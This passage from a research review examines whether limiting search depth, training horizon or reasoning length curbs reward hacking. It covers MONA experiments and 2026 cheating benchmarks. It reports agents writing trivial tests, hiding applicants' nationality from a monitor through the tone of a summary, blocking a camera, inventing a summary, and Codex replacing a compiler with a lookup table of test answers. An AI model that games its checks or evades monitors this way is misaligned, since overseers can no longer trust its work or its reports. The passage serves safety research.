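In another experiment, Hamrick and colleagues replaced trained agents' usual search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the policy's suggestions. Performance dropped sharply, even when the agents could use a perfect simulator of the game. Sokoban has five actions, so an agent with five simulations looks one step ahead and takes the action with the highest estimated value. This agent played much worse than one that followed its policy without any search. The researchers suggest that the value estimates were poor for actions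 the policy rarely took. One-step search is as good as full search only if the estimates are accurate for every action, including those rarely tried in training.

More search did not reliably help the trained agents either. With 625 simulations per action, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual number, possibly because errors in the learned model accumulated. With a perfect simulator, more search typically raised the score by about 2 points. Search was somewhat more useful in unfamiliar situations. Agents that had trained on only a few Pacman mazes gained most from searching in new ones, though they never came close to matching agents trained on mazes of the new kind.

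Hamrick and colleagues conclude that many popular test tasks may not require sophisticated reasoning. Their scores also measure skill rather than harm. The researchers wanted a high score in every task, and nobody gave shallow and deep searchers a faulty reward to see which exploited it more. A cap on search depth that halves an agent's score at Go may not halve its ability to find a loophole, since a loophole can be much easier to find than a good move.

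### How much lookahead a task requires

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) asked what makes some tasks easy to learn without search. They collected 155 environments without randomness: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on levels of other video games and 33 on small grid worlds. They limited each one to between 10 and 200 steps so that a computer could list every situation an agent might reach, up to 100 million, and calculate the best policy exactly.

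They also calculated the value of random play, which is the average total reward an agent would collect if it took a given action and then acted at random until the end. In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent that always takes the action with the highest such value plays optimally, so it doesn't need to plan beyond its next action.

The researchers compared this with the results of PPO, a standard training algorithm that does no search. They gave PPO 5 million steps of experience in each environment.

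| | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on the value of random play is optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Acting on the value of random play is not optimal | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77 percent of the environments where random play reveals the best action and in 29 percent of the others.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this finding into a simple algorithm. At each step, it tries every sequence of k actions, follows each sequence with m rounds of random play, and averages the total rewards. It keeps the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. For a game of T steps with A possible actions, this takes T² × A^k × m steps of experience. The effective horizon H combines the depth k and the number of random rounds m in one figure:

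H = minimum over k of [ k + log_A(m_k) ]

Here m_k is the smallest number of random rounds that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The total experience needed is T² × A^H. With four actions, one step of lookahead and 64 random rounds give 1 + 3 = 4. Three steps of lookahead and 4 random rounds also give 3 + 1 = 4, so more random play can make up for less depth.

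The effective horizon can be short even when the reward arrives late. Suppose every correct action earns a point, but the agent receives all its points at the end of the game. An agent that ignores everything beyond its lookahead would have to look ahead to the end. If it instead estimates later rewards by playing randomly to the end, one step of lookahead is enough to see which first action leads to more points. Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar gap in the first 50 steps of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. An agent needs 44 steps of lookahead if it ignores all later rewards, but only one if it estimates them with random play.

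The same method would find the cleaning robot's hack. If the robot has six actions to choose from, three random actions after tipping the bin will clear the spill about once in 216 attempts. With enough random rounds, tipping the bin therefore earns more reward on average than standing still, so a robot that looks one step ahead will tip it.

Search depth matters in environments where random play is a poor guide. The next table gives the lookahead an agent needs in two Atari games at different game lengths.

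| Game | Steps played | Lookahead needed if random play follows | Lookahead needed if later rewards are ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 20 | 1 | 13 |
| Breakout | 50 | 3 | 20 |
| Breakout | 70 | 40 | 61 |
| Breakout | 200 | 105 | 108 |
| Pong | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| Pong | 50 | 13 | 25 |
| Pong | 100 | 42 | 25 |

In Breakout the player bats a ball against a wall of bricks, and these versions end as soon as the player misses. The jump after 50 steps probably occurs because a random player soon misses, so its average result gives almost no information about the later game. In the longest version of Pong, an agent that uses random play to estimate the rest of the game needs 42 steps of lookahead, while an agent that ignores the rest of the game needs only 25.

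Depth also matters when rewards are very rare. If only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward, the effective horizon is about as long as the game. A cap on search depth is most promising in this case. Suppose a plan to seize control takes 30 exact steps, with two options at each step. After a correct first step, random play would complete the plan about once in 537 million attempts, so a shallow search that relies on random play would almost certainly miss it.

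But training can overcome this limit, because a trained network does not have to rely on random play or learn each step separately. In Pong with 30 steps, the simple algorithm needed over 80 million steps of experience and PPO fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues think that PPO's network learned to hit the ball once and reused the skill, which their measure cannot capture. The measure still correctly predicted whether PPO would find an optimal policy in 86 percent of the environments, and its correlation with how much experience PPO needed was 0.81. However, it applies only to environments without randomness, and calculating it requires listing every situation, which nobody could do for the real world.

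### Chess without search

Chess is a harder test, because good play depends on long sequences of exact moves and there are far too many positions to memorize. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a neural network to play it without search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. At 50 milliseconds per move, the 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

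The largest network had 270 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It learned to predict Stockfish's estimates, and it played by rating each legal move and choosing the highest-rated one, without simulating any replies. In fast games against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33 percent of the starting positions had appeared in its training data.

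Search still makes a program considerably stronger. Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament that included their network, Stockfish, and two programs that learned by playing against themselves: DeepMind's AlphaZero and the open-source Leela Chess Zero. For AlphaZero and Leela, the middle column gives the rating of the value network alone.

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
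| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network, and Stockfish as its teacher | 2299 | 2711 |

The differences are between 410 and 480 rating points. A player rated 440 points higher than an opponent should score about 93 percent of the available points, counting draws as half. A chess program banned from searching would therefore be at a serious disadvantage against programs that search, but would still beat almost every person.

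The network's 2895 rating came from games against humans. Against other programs on Lichess, it reached only 2299. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people often resign lost positions while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings are hard to compare, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

Their program also used some search. The network rated all certain wins as equally good and kept no plan from one move to the next, so on its own it could start a checkmate in five moves, switch to a different one on the next move, and never finish a won game. When the network gave each of its five best moves a more than 99 percent chance of winning, the program checked them with Stockfish. If Stockfish also evaluated them as winning, the program played the move Stockfish ranked highest.

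Later networks support the main result. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a newer Leela network that plays at grandmaster level with a single pass per move. It won all five of its games against a player rated above 2100. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) includes a position with a fortress, a defence that the stronger side can never break. Search has trouble with fortresses because looking ahead a finite number of moves cannot prove that the defence will hold. The paper's network found the only move that saves the game and correctly rated the position as a draw.

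### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that plays well without an external search may still look ahead internally. Hubinger and colleagues predicted that pressure for compact policies would favour learned search. Chess is a good place to test this because researchers know the best line of play in many positions.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined Leela's policy network, which takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they selected about 22,500 that this network solved and a smaller, weaker one did not.

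In one of the puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook moves to h4, which is checkmate. The network only has to output the knight move, but if it looks ahead, it should also contain information about the rook's later move. Jenner and colleagues looked for this information in three ways.

They first replaced the internal numbers for one square at a time with numbers from a slightly altered position. In the tenth layer, doing this to the square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) had an average effect large enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 percent. For squares with no special role in the puzzle, the largest effect was on average equivalent to a drop from 50 to 37 percent.

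They then looked for connections that carry information between squares. One component in the twelfth layer often passes information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, blocking that connection, one of about 1.5 million, had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50 percent to 18 percent or lower.

Finally, they trained a probe, a small model that predicts a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. The probe recovered the player's second move with 92 percent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15 percent on an untrained copy of the network, so the probe was not computing the move on its own.

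These results apply to difficult puzzles that the network solves, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that it looks ahead in every position. In 83 percent of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The researchers followed only one line of play, so they could not tell whether the network compares several lines.

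*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to longer lines and to positions with two good options. A probe could still find traces of the player's fourth move, six half-moves after the first, but with low accuracy. When the network gave two first moves about equal probability, disturbing the square of a later move in one line often made it favour the other line, which suggests that it weighs alternatives. The details depended heavily on the type of position. The connection that Jenner and colleagues had found mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and less in other puzzles. Cruz concludes that the evidence cannot settle whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

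The network can also look ahead correctly and then play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which move the same network would have chosen after each layer. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which a middle layer had the right answer but the final output did not. Signs of look-ahead were present in these puzzles too, but the later layers had replaced the solution, often a sacrifice, with a quieter and safer move. When the researchers adjusted the network to weaken this tendency to choose safer moves, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had got wrong.

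A preference learned in training can hide look-ahead from a developer who tries to verify that a system does not plan by watching only its moves. The methods that revealed look-ahead in the chess network Leela relied on puzzles with a known best line and on the network having a separate set of numbers for each square. Most systems have neither, so failing to find look-ahead in them would be weak evidence that it is absent.

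Limiting the number of layers might restrict internal look-ahead more directly, because each layer can do only a small part of a long calculation. Ruoss and colleagues compared small networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. Those with 8, 16 or 32 layers solved about 80 percent of the puzzles, while those with 2 and 4 layers solved 55 and 41 percent. Nobody examined how the shallow networks chose their moves, so they may have lacked look-ahead or some other ability.

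### Earlier search stored in the network

These chess networks play without search, but they learned from programs that searched. Ruoss and colleagues' network learned to predict Stockfish's estimates. The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from the tree searches of an earlier Leela network, and MuZero's policy learns to imitate MuZero's own searches. Removing search from a finished program therefore leaves much of what the network learned from earlier searches, and the network may itself have learned to look ahead.

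To restrict planning with a depth limit, a developer would also have to apply the limit to the search that produces the training data. In Hamrick and colleagues' experiments, limiting search to one step during training typically reduced agents' performance far more than removing search after training.

Copying a search program has one advantage for safety. Ruoss and colleagues argue that a network trained on an existing program's judgements is unlikely to become much better than that program, so the method should not suddenly produce unknown abilities. Developers could study the program before training the network. AlphaZero and MuZero are not limited by an existing program, because improving the network improves the search, which then produces better training data.

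Even a ban on search during training would not stop an agent from learning long plans. PPO does not search, but it found optimal policies in 95 of Laidlaw and colleagues' 155 environments, some of them at least 100 steps long. In the Atari games and video-game levels, the researchers used a discount factor of 1, so an action could earn full credit for a reward at the end of the game. The agent could then learn to work towards that reward without simulating future steps.

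## Experiments that train agents on short horizons

Capping the training horizon removes the delayed credit that let PPO learn long plans without searching. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested such a cap at Google DeepMind in *MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In its safety plan, DeepMind preferred this kind of training to other ways of limiting optimization.

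### Credit for one step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an agent so that each action maximizes the immediate reward plus everything the agent can expect to earn afterwards. MONA drops the later rewards and puts an overseer's judgement in their place. For an action a in situation s, training maximizes

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

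Suppose the cleaning robot has a clear floor and two steps left in the night. It can stand still, or it can tip the bin and then clear the spill, which earns a point. Clearing a mess counts as one step here. The overseer doesn't know about the hack but sees no reason to tip a bin, so tipping gets an approval of −0.2 and everything else gets 0.

| | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
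| Stand still twice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tip the bin, then clear the spill | −0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |

Ordinary training compares the totals, so the robot learns to tip the bin despite the overseer's disapproval. Under MONA it learns to stand still, because MONA trains the first step on the first column alone. The robot no longer has an incentive to make work for itself, but it still has one to earn as much as possible within each step. If closing the lens cover earned a point immediately, MONA would reinforce doing so unless the overseer's disapproval outweighed the point. The robot would also gain from making a step look more useful to the overseer than it is.

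Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. When choosing an action under MONA, an agent has an incentive to control the reward and approval for that step but not any later situation or reward, whereas ordinary training gives it an incentive to control all of them.

The protection depends on the source of the approval. If the approval equals the highest total reward the agent could still earn, MONA finds the same hacks as a one-step search with a perfect value function. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the reward a human expert would go on to earn, the agent earns at least as much of the proxy reward as the expert.

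### Tests that any program can pass

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, reads a programming problem, writes ten tests, and then writes code to pass them. Another copy of the model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The reward for the code is the share of tests it passes, minus a small penalty for length. The model can hack this reward by writing tests that are correct but trivial, as in the safety plan's coding example. The researchers instructed the model to act as a bad programmer because it otherwise did so well on these problems that training could improve it little.

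After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was hacking consistently. Given a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using the numbers 1 to 5 already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged, which took eight fewer characters than sorting it and saved 0.016 points. The MONA agent's program for the same problem sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary agent switched to programs that always return the same value.

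Over ten runs of each method, the MONA agents earned less of the measured reward than the ordinary agents, which had learned to inflate it. The MONA agents did better on separate, high-quality tests not used in training.

It is less clear why the MONA agents wrote good tests at all. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) pointed out to Lindner, one of MONA's developers, that trivial tests are also correct and so should score as well as thorough ones. Lindner replied that the model scoring the tests probably gave thorough ones slightly higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. Both methods used the same scoring, so the different results come from the different training. But if trivial tests had scored exactly as well, MONA would not have trained the agents to avoid them.

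### Loan decisions and a hidden signal

The second experiment tests whether an agent learns to hide information from a monitor. The same language model summarizes an invented loan application, then accepts or rejects it after seeing only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicts the correct decision (accept Welsh applicants, reject English ones), while comparing income with expenses predicts it 70 percent of the time. The agent is supposed to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalizes any hint of it in the summary. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the best average reward without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

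The ordinary agent scored nearly 1 and received almost no penalties. It had learned to describe Welsh applicants more favourably than English ones. One applicant, a teacher, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When her application said she was Welsh, the agent noted "a very low debt-to-income ratio" in its summary. When the researchers changed only her nationality, it warned of "very little disposable income". Changing nationalities in this way across the data greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score, which confirms that its decisions depended on nationality.

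The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. It could have earned roughly 0.6 more points per application, but only by using information it was supposed to ignore.

At one point, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them. The ordinary agent still left nationality out and signalled it through the tone of the summary. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. The penalty therefore did not cause the agent to hide it.

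MONA may have done well partly because the task was easy. Lindner told Filan that each application contained only about five to ten relevant facts, so the agent could repeat them all, even though nothing in the first step rewarded a useful summary. Lindner expected some loss of performance with long applications and short summaries. MONA also trains the second step to use any clue in a summary, even an accidental one, and Lindner thought that with stronger training the agent might find such clues.

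### A camera the agent can block

The third experiment uses a simple grid world where the researchers could vary the horizon. An agent on a 4-by-4 grid is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 per step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The hack is to block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

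Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from the reward that a well-behaved policy, which pushes in only one box, would earn from each position. Blocking the camera brings that policy no closer to its goal, so the agent gets no extra approval for it.

In the main version, a program computes the agent's policy by looking ahead a set number of steps, which acts as the planning horizon. With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box, as intended. As the horizon grew towards the full 50 steps, the agent blocked the camera from more and more starting positions. Its behavior changed once the horizon covered both the preparation and the resulting reward, a threshold similar to those for seizing control. Making the boxes semi-transparent, so that blocking the camera took two or three of them, made longer horizons safe.

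Poor approval also limits how short the horizon can be. When the researchers added a lot of random noise to the approval, an agent with a one-step horizon often failed the task, but a somewhat longer horizon made up for the noise. Lindner gave about 5 to 15 steps as an example of a range that still produced good behaviour without hacking. The noise did less damage than Lindner had expected, but an overseer who consistently misjudges one kind of action could do more harm than random errors.

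Neural networks trained with PPO also showed the same contrast between ordinary training and MONA. When training started from a network that always hacked, MONA stopped it from hacking. So MONA doesn't work only by keeping agents from discovering the hack.

A longer horizon usually leads to more reward and more hacking, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues give an example like this one, in which an agent chooses between two paths at the start.

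| Path | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

With a horizon of one step, the agent takes the upper path. With two steps, it takes the lower one, because −1 + 10 is more than 1 − 10. With three, it takes the upper path again, which the one-step agent chose only by luck. The first stage of a long hack may likewise happen to bring a high short-term reward. Farquhar and colleagues therefore can't prove that a horizon of M steps excludes every hack longer than M steps, though they consider stumbling on a hack much less dangerous than planning one.

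### Approval that depends on outcomes

If the overseer judges an action by its results, the agent is again rewarded for the action's later effects, which MONA is designed to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan task by having a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary and using the reward for that decision as the summary's approval. The agent quickly learned to signal nationality through tone again, because the tone also influenced the fixed copy.

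They rank ways of forming the approval from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer forms the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Excludes plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | Excludes plans that the overseer doesn't understand |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
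| Finishes the task in a realistic simulator | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the real task and passes back the reward | Identical to ordinary training |

Filan described the dangerous case as one of partial foresight, in which the overseer foresees the payoff of a hack but not how the agent will get it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the payoff has no reason to approve the preparation, and one who understands the whole hack will reject it. As an example of partial foresight, an agent might propose handing its work to a company or another program that reliably meets its targets. The overseer can predict that the company or program will meet them, but not how. Lindner thought such cases less likely than the other two when people make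 the predictions, but had no general method for designing approval that avoids them.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began testing this ranking in the camera world. Heath first confirmed the original PPO results from DeepMind's released data, without repeating the full training. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5 percent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. The MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent. Heath reran the version that computes the policy exactly.

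Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a learned one. Two small models predicted how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour and to the hack, and the approval was the difference between these predictions. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9 percent of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

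Heath did not test approval based on simulated or real outcomes, so the loan task is still the main experimental evidence that outcome-based approval brings hacking back.

### Hacks that fit inside one step

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the coding experiment, for example, agents sometimes wrote programs that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. The length penalty discouraged this because such programs are long. Flattery is another single-step hack, since a chatbot can please its user with one misleading reply.

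Farquhar and colleagues argue that hacks carried out within one step are easier to detect, because the agent has fewer ways to mislead people or reach situations they don't understand. This argument is weaker for large steps, since an overseer who judges a whole day's work as one step has to find any hack the agent carried out that day. Lindner suggests using the longest step in which the agent could not cause a catastrophe or set up an irreversible plan, perhaps an hour's work instead of a day's. For a system far more capable than people, that step might have to be very short, and Farquhar and colleagues don't know how short.

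Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add in the blog post *MONA* that an agent may have goals of its own that differ from its reward. It could then choose one step that commits it to those goals later, even though MONA gives it no incentive to do so. A reader of the post worried that agents would learn actions that look good to the overseer but accomplish nothing. One reply recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action, and letting the agent take perhaps 100 small actions, such as mouse clicks, in each step. That should prevent simple errors, but it also makes the steps larger and approval slightly more dependent on outcomes.

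MONA also excludes good plans that people don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could have produced "Move 37", which surprised experts when DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played it against the champion Lee Sedol. Filan was less sure, since experts took the move seriously once they saw it. Filan proposed measuring the loss by training a Go program with approval from a strong amateur's value function and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur.

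All three tasks were artificial, and Lindner said the main thing the project lacked was realistic demonstrations. The team also tried a fourth task, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, but ordinary training never settled on collusion, so MONA had no hack to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks they thought developers could still detect and correct. Lindner noted, however, that training chatbots on human feedback usually rewards one response at a time, and called such training "kind of MONA already".

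### Long-run incentives from an outer loop

A developer can limit training to one step and still get an agent that gives up reward now for more later, if another part of the process selects for long-run results. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrates this with an agent that plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. If the agent cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round.

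| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. But whatever the agent did in the previous round, defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current one. A learner with a discount factor of 0 should therefore always defect. Defecting is the desired result in this test because it means the learner ignores the future.

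Without an outer loop, the learners almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each learner still had a discount factor of 0, but those that happened to cooperate tended to score higher, so the outer loop copied them. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating.

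Short-sighted learning could also fail without an outer loop. An agent trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, still cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs with a discount factor of 0. The agent usually repeated its last move, so its estimates mostly reflected the rewards for cooperating twice in a row (0) and defecting twice in a row (−0.5). The estimated value of the current move therefore included the benefit of the previous one.

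As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the game after every round, so that another learner benefited from its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen in plain learners, although it remained as high as 20 percent in one setting with ten learners.

The remedy did not work well in a more complicated simulation of a news site. The outer loop produced recommenders that predicted clicks more accurately, but also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. This faster change appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60 percent, which suggests that a weak system can pass such a test even if a stronger version would fail it.

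The same problem could arise with MONA if developers keep whichever trained agent gets the most reward over whole tasks, because that selection is also an outer loop. The risk is probably smaller if they compare only a few agents, since small populations cooperated less in Krueger and colleagues' tests.

### From short episodes to longer goals

Even without an outer loop, an agent trained on short episodes might come to pursue goals that extend beyond them. Short training gives it no incentive to do so, but doesn't rule it out. Developers may even want this. According to *Is scheming more likely in models trained to have long-term goals?*, a company that wants a model to maximize its profit over a year can't run many year-long training episodes, so it may try to instil the long-term goal through short ones.

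Recent experiments show that the training horizon affects how long an agent keeps working. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) describes web-browsing agents that were limited to five steps per task in training. In later tests, they often stopped too early even when allowed many more steps. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) explains a similar effect in language models that reason before answering. Rewarding only answers that finish within a limit discourages longer reasoning and gives the model no practice at continuing past the limit. Training on long reasoning is expensive, so the paper proposes another method to overcome this effect. Developers have commercial reasons to remove a habit of stopping early, so it may not last as a safeguard.

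Training on longer horizons can make agents less reliable and less efficient on some tasks. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents that type commands into a computer. On a text-editing task, the agent with the longest training horizon succeeded in three of eight attempts and averaged 23.1 rounds of work per attempt. An agent trained on half that horizon succeeded in five of eight and averaged 13 rounds. On another task, the agent with the longer horizon often produced a working program, noticed a small formatting problem, and then kept correcting it or broke the program.

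These results concern persistence, which is different from having long-term goals. An agent that stops after five steps could still use them to prepare something for a later episode, and one that works for hours may aim only to finish its current task. It seems that no one has yet directly tested whether models trained on short episodes pursue rewards beyond those episodes.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) comes closer, because it examines what a model is trying to achieve. The researchers used invented documents to teach copies of a model that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers wanted another, then observed which the copies followed. Versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in a training run followed the grader more often. The experiment doesn't show whether those versions cared only about reward in the current episode or also about reward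 in later ones. But the researchers note that their method can measure other tendencies. For example, someone could teach a model that an action lowers its reward in this episode and raises it in the next, and see whether the model takes it.

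## Measurements of task length, reasoning effort and cheating in language-model agents

MONA limited how far ahead rewards could influence an agent's training. People can also restrict a trained language model by capping how long it reasons, how many actions it takes or how many tokens it uses. The case for such a cap depends on whether longer work is more harmful. In 2026 several groups collected evidence on this, mostly about cheating, which here means reward hacking by a trained model.

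A direct test of a cap changes only the limit and keeps the model and task the same. Comparing short tasks with long ones gives weaker evidence, because long tasks tend to differ in other ways, such as difficulty and how easily an agent can check its work. The exact rates also go out of date quickly, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models than the ones in these studies.

### More reasoning, slightly more cheating

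In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by cheating. In one, the model has to complete several tasks described in text files, one of which is empty. A script checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the script, then invented a summary of an article that didn't exist. In another setting, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

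The researchers kept the tasks the same and varied the reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant a budget of 2,480 reasoning tokens and high effort meant 16,000. For o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, they used the developers' low and high settings.

Averaged over the eight settings, all six models cheated more at high reasoning effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. The increase was largest for the OpenAI models. Each model cheated less at high effort in at least one setting. In the sales setting, for example, the Claude models cheated less with more reasoning, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated more.

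When the researchers also turned reasoning off completely for the two Claude models, both cheated at least as often as at any other setting. They should have cheated least if cheating required long deliberation. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had considered that reasoning might help a model work out an exploit, or might give it a chance to reconsider one it would otherwise carry out without deliberating. If both happen, a tighter cap on reasoning can reduce cheating up to a point and then increase it.

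Training seems to affect cheating more than reasoning effort does. In four pairs of openly available models, the version with further reinforcement learning on reasoning cheated 32 to 170 percent more often than the earlier version. Instructions can also have a large effect. When the researchers told models not to record invalid sales, cheating in the sales setting fell almost to zero.

This experiment directly tests a cap on reasoning, not on actions. The researchers made most exploits easy to carry out to compare weak and strong models, and they included no long coding projects.

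### Longer chains and hidden checks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) varied the number of steps instead. Thirteen models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, worked through chains of one to seven connected tasks. In one family of tasks, the agent cleans a set of records, checks them, extracts features, trains a small model and then evaluates it.

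Cheating was rare in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five, then levelled off or fell slightly. In the first four steps, agents can check their own results, for instance by counting records. The fifth is the first step that the grader judges by data or criteria the agent can't see, and Thaman attributes the jump to this loss of self-checking. Since both length and the ability to self-check change at the fifth step, the jump alone doesn't justify stopping agents after four.

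Length and checkability therefore change together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Moving the hidden check to the second step, or building a seven-step chain without one, could separate them. Chains of much simpler tasks, such as comparing version numbers, showed a similar trend at lower cheating rates, so length may also have its own effect. But each model attempted only five chains of each length, so one cheating run changes a model's rate at that length by 20 percentage points.

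In another comparison, Thaman left the opportunities for cheating unchanged but made the tasks harder to complete honestly. The harder versions had more data, misleading files, additional hidden checks, and tighter limits on time and memory. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls (commands to other software), compared with 12 in the standard versions. All 13 models cheated more often on the harder versions. The rate for o3 rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0 to 1.8 percent, an increase too small to be significant by itself.

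Thaman concludes that models cheat when cheating is simpler than honest work. Cheating increased when budgets were tightened, but many other things changed at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered most.

Securing the environment reduced cheating without shortening the tasks or the agents' reasoning. Measures such as removing files that contained answers and running the grader where the agent couldn't access it cut the average cheating rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent. The success rate hardly changed, falling from 83.2 to 82.8 percent.

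### Larger programs and longer searches

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small program that reads data files to a complete operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that each checked one feature, while hidden tests combined those features. For example, a database program might pass the visible tests for joining two tables and for grouping rows, but fail a hidden test that requires both in one query. The researchers measured cheating as the gap between the shares of visible and hidden tests that a program passed.

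The agents tested were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. Nearly all of them did very well on the visible tests. On tasks whose reference solution has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, the largest gap between the pass rates on visible and hidden tests was 21 percentage points. Above 25,000 lines, it was 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and no hidden one.

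These numbers compare different tasks, and nobody capped the length of the programs. Program size also explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap. The researchers inspected the programs and found few deliberate exploits. More often, features worked separately but not together. A larger program has more combinations of features that can fail, so the gap could grow with size even if no agent tried to cheat.

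One very large program, a C compiler of 186,000 lines, had a fairly small gap of 14.5 points, compared with a median of 55 for agents that worked alone on the same kind of compiler. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the large compiler under continuous human supervision, using a different and much larger set of tests.

The clearest deliberate exploit was shorter than the genuine attempt at the task. Codex, asked to write a C compiler, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and had its own "compiler" look up each program there. This passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.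 A 5,000-line cap would have excluded the genuine compiler and allowed the table.

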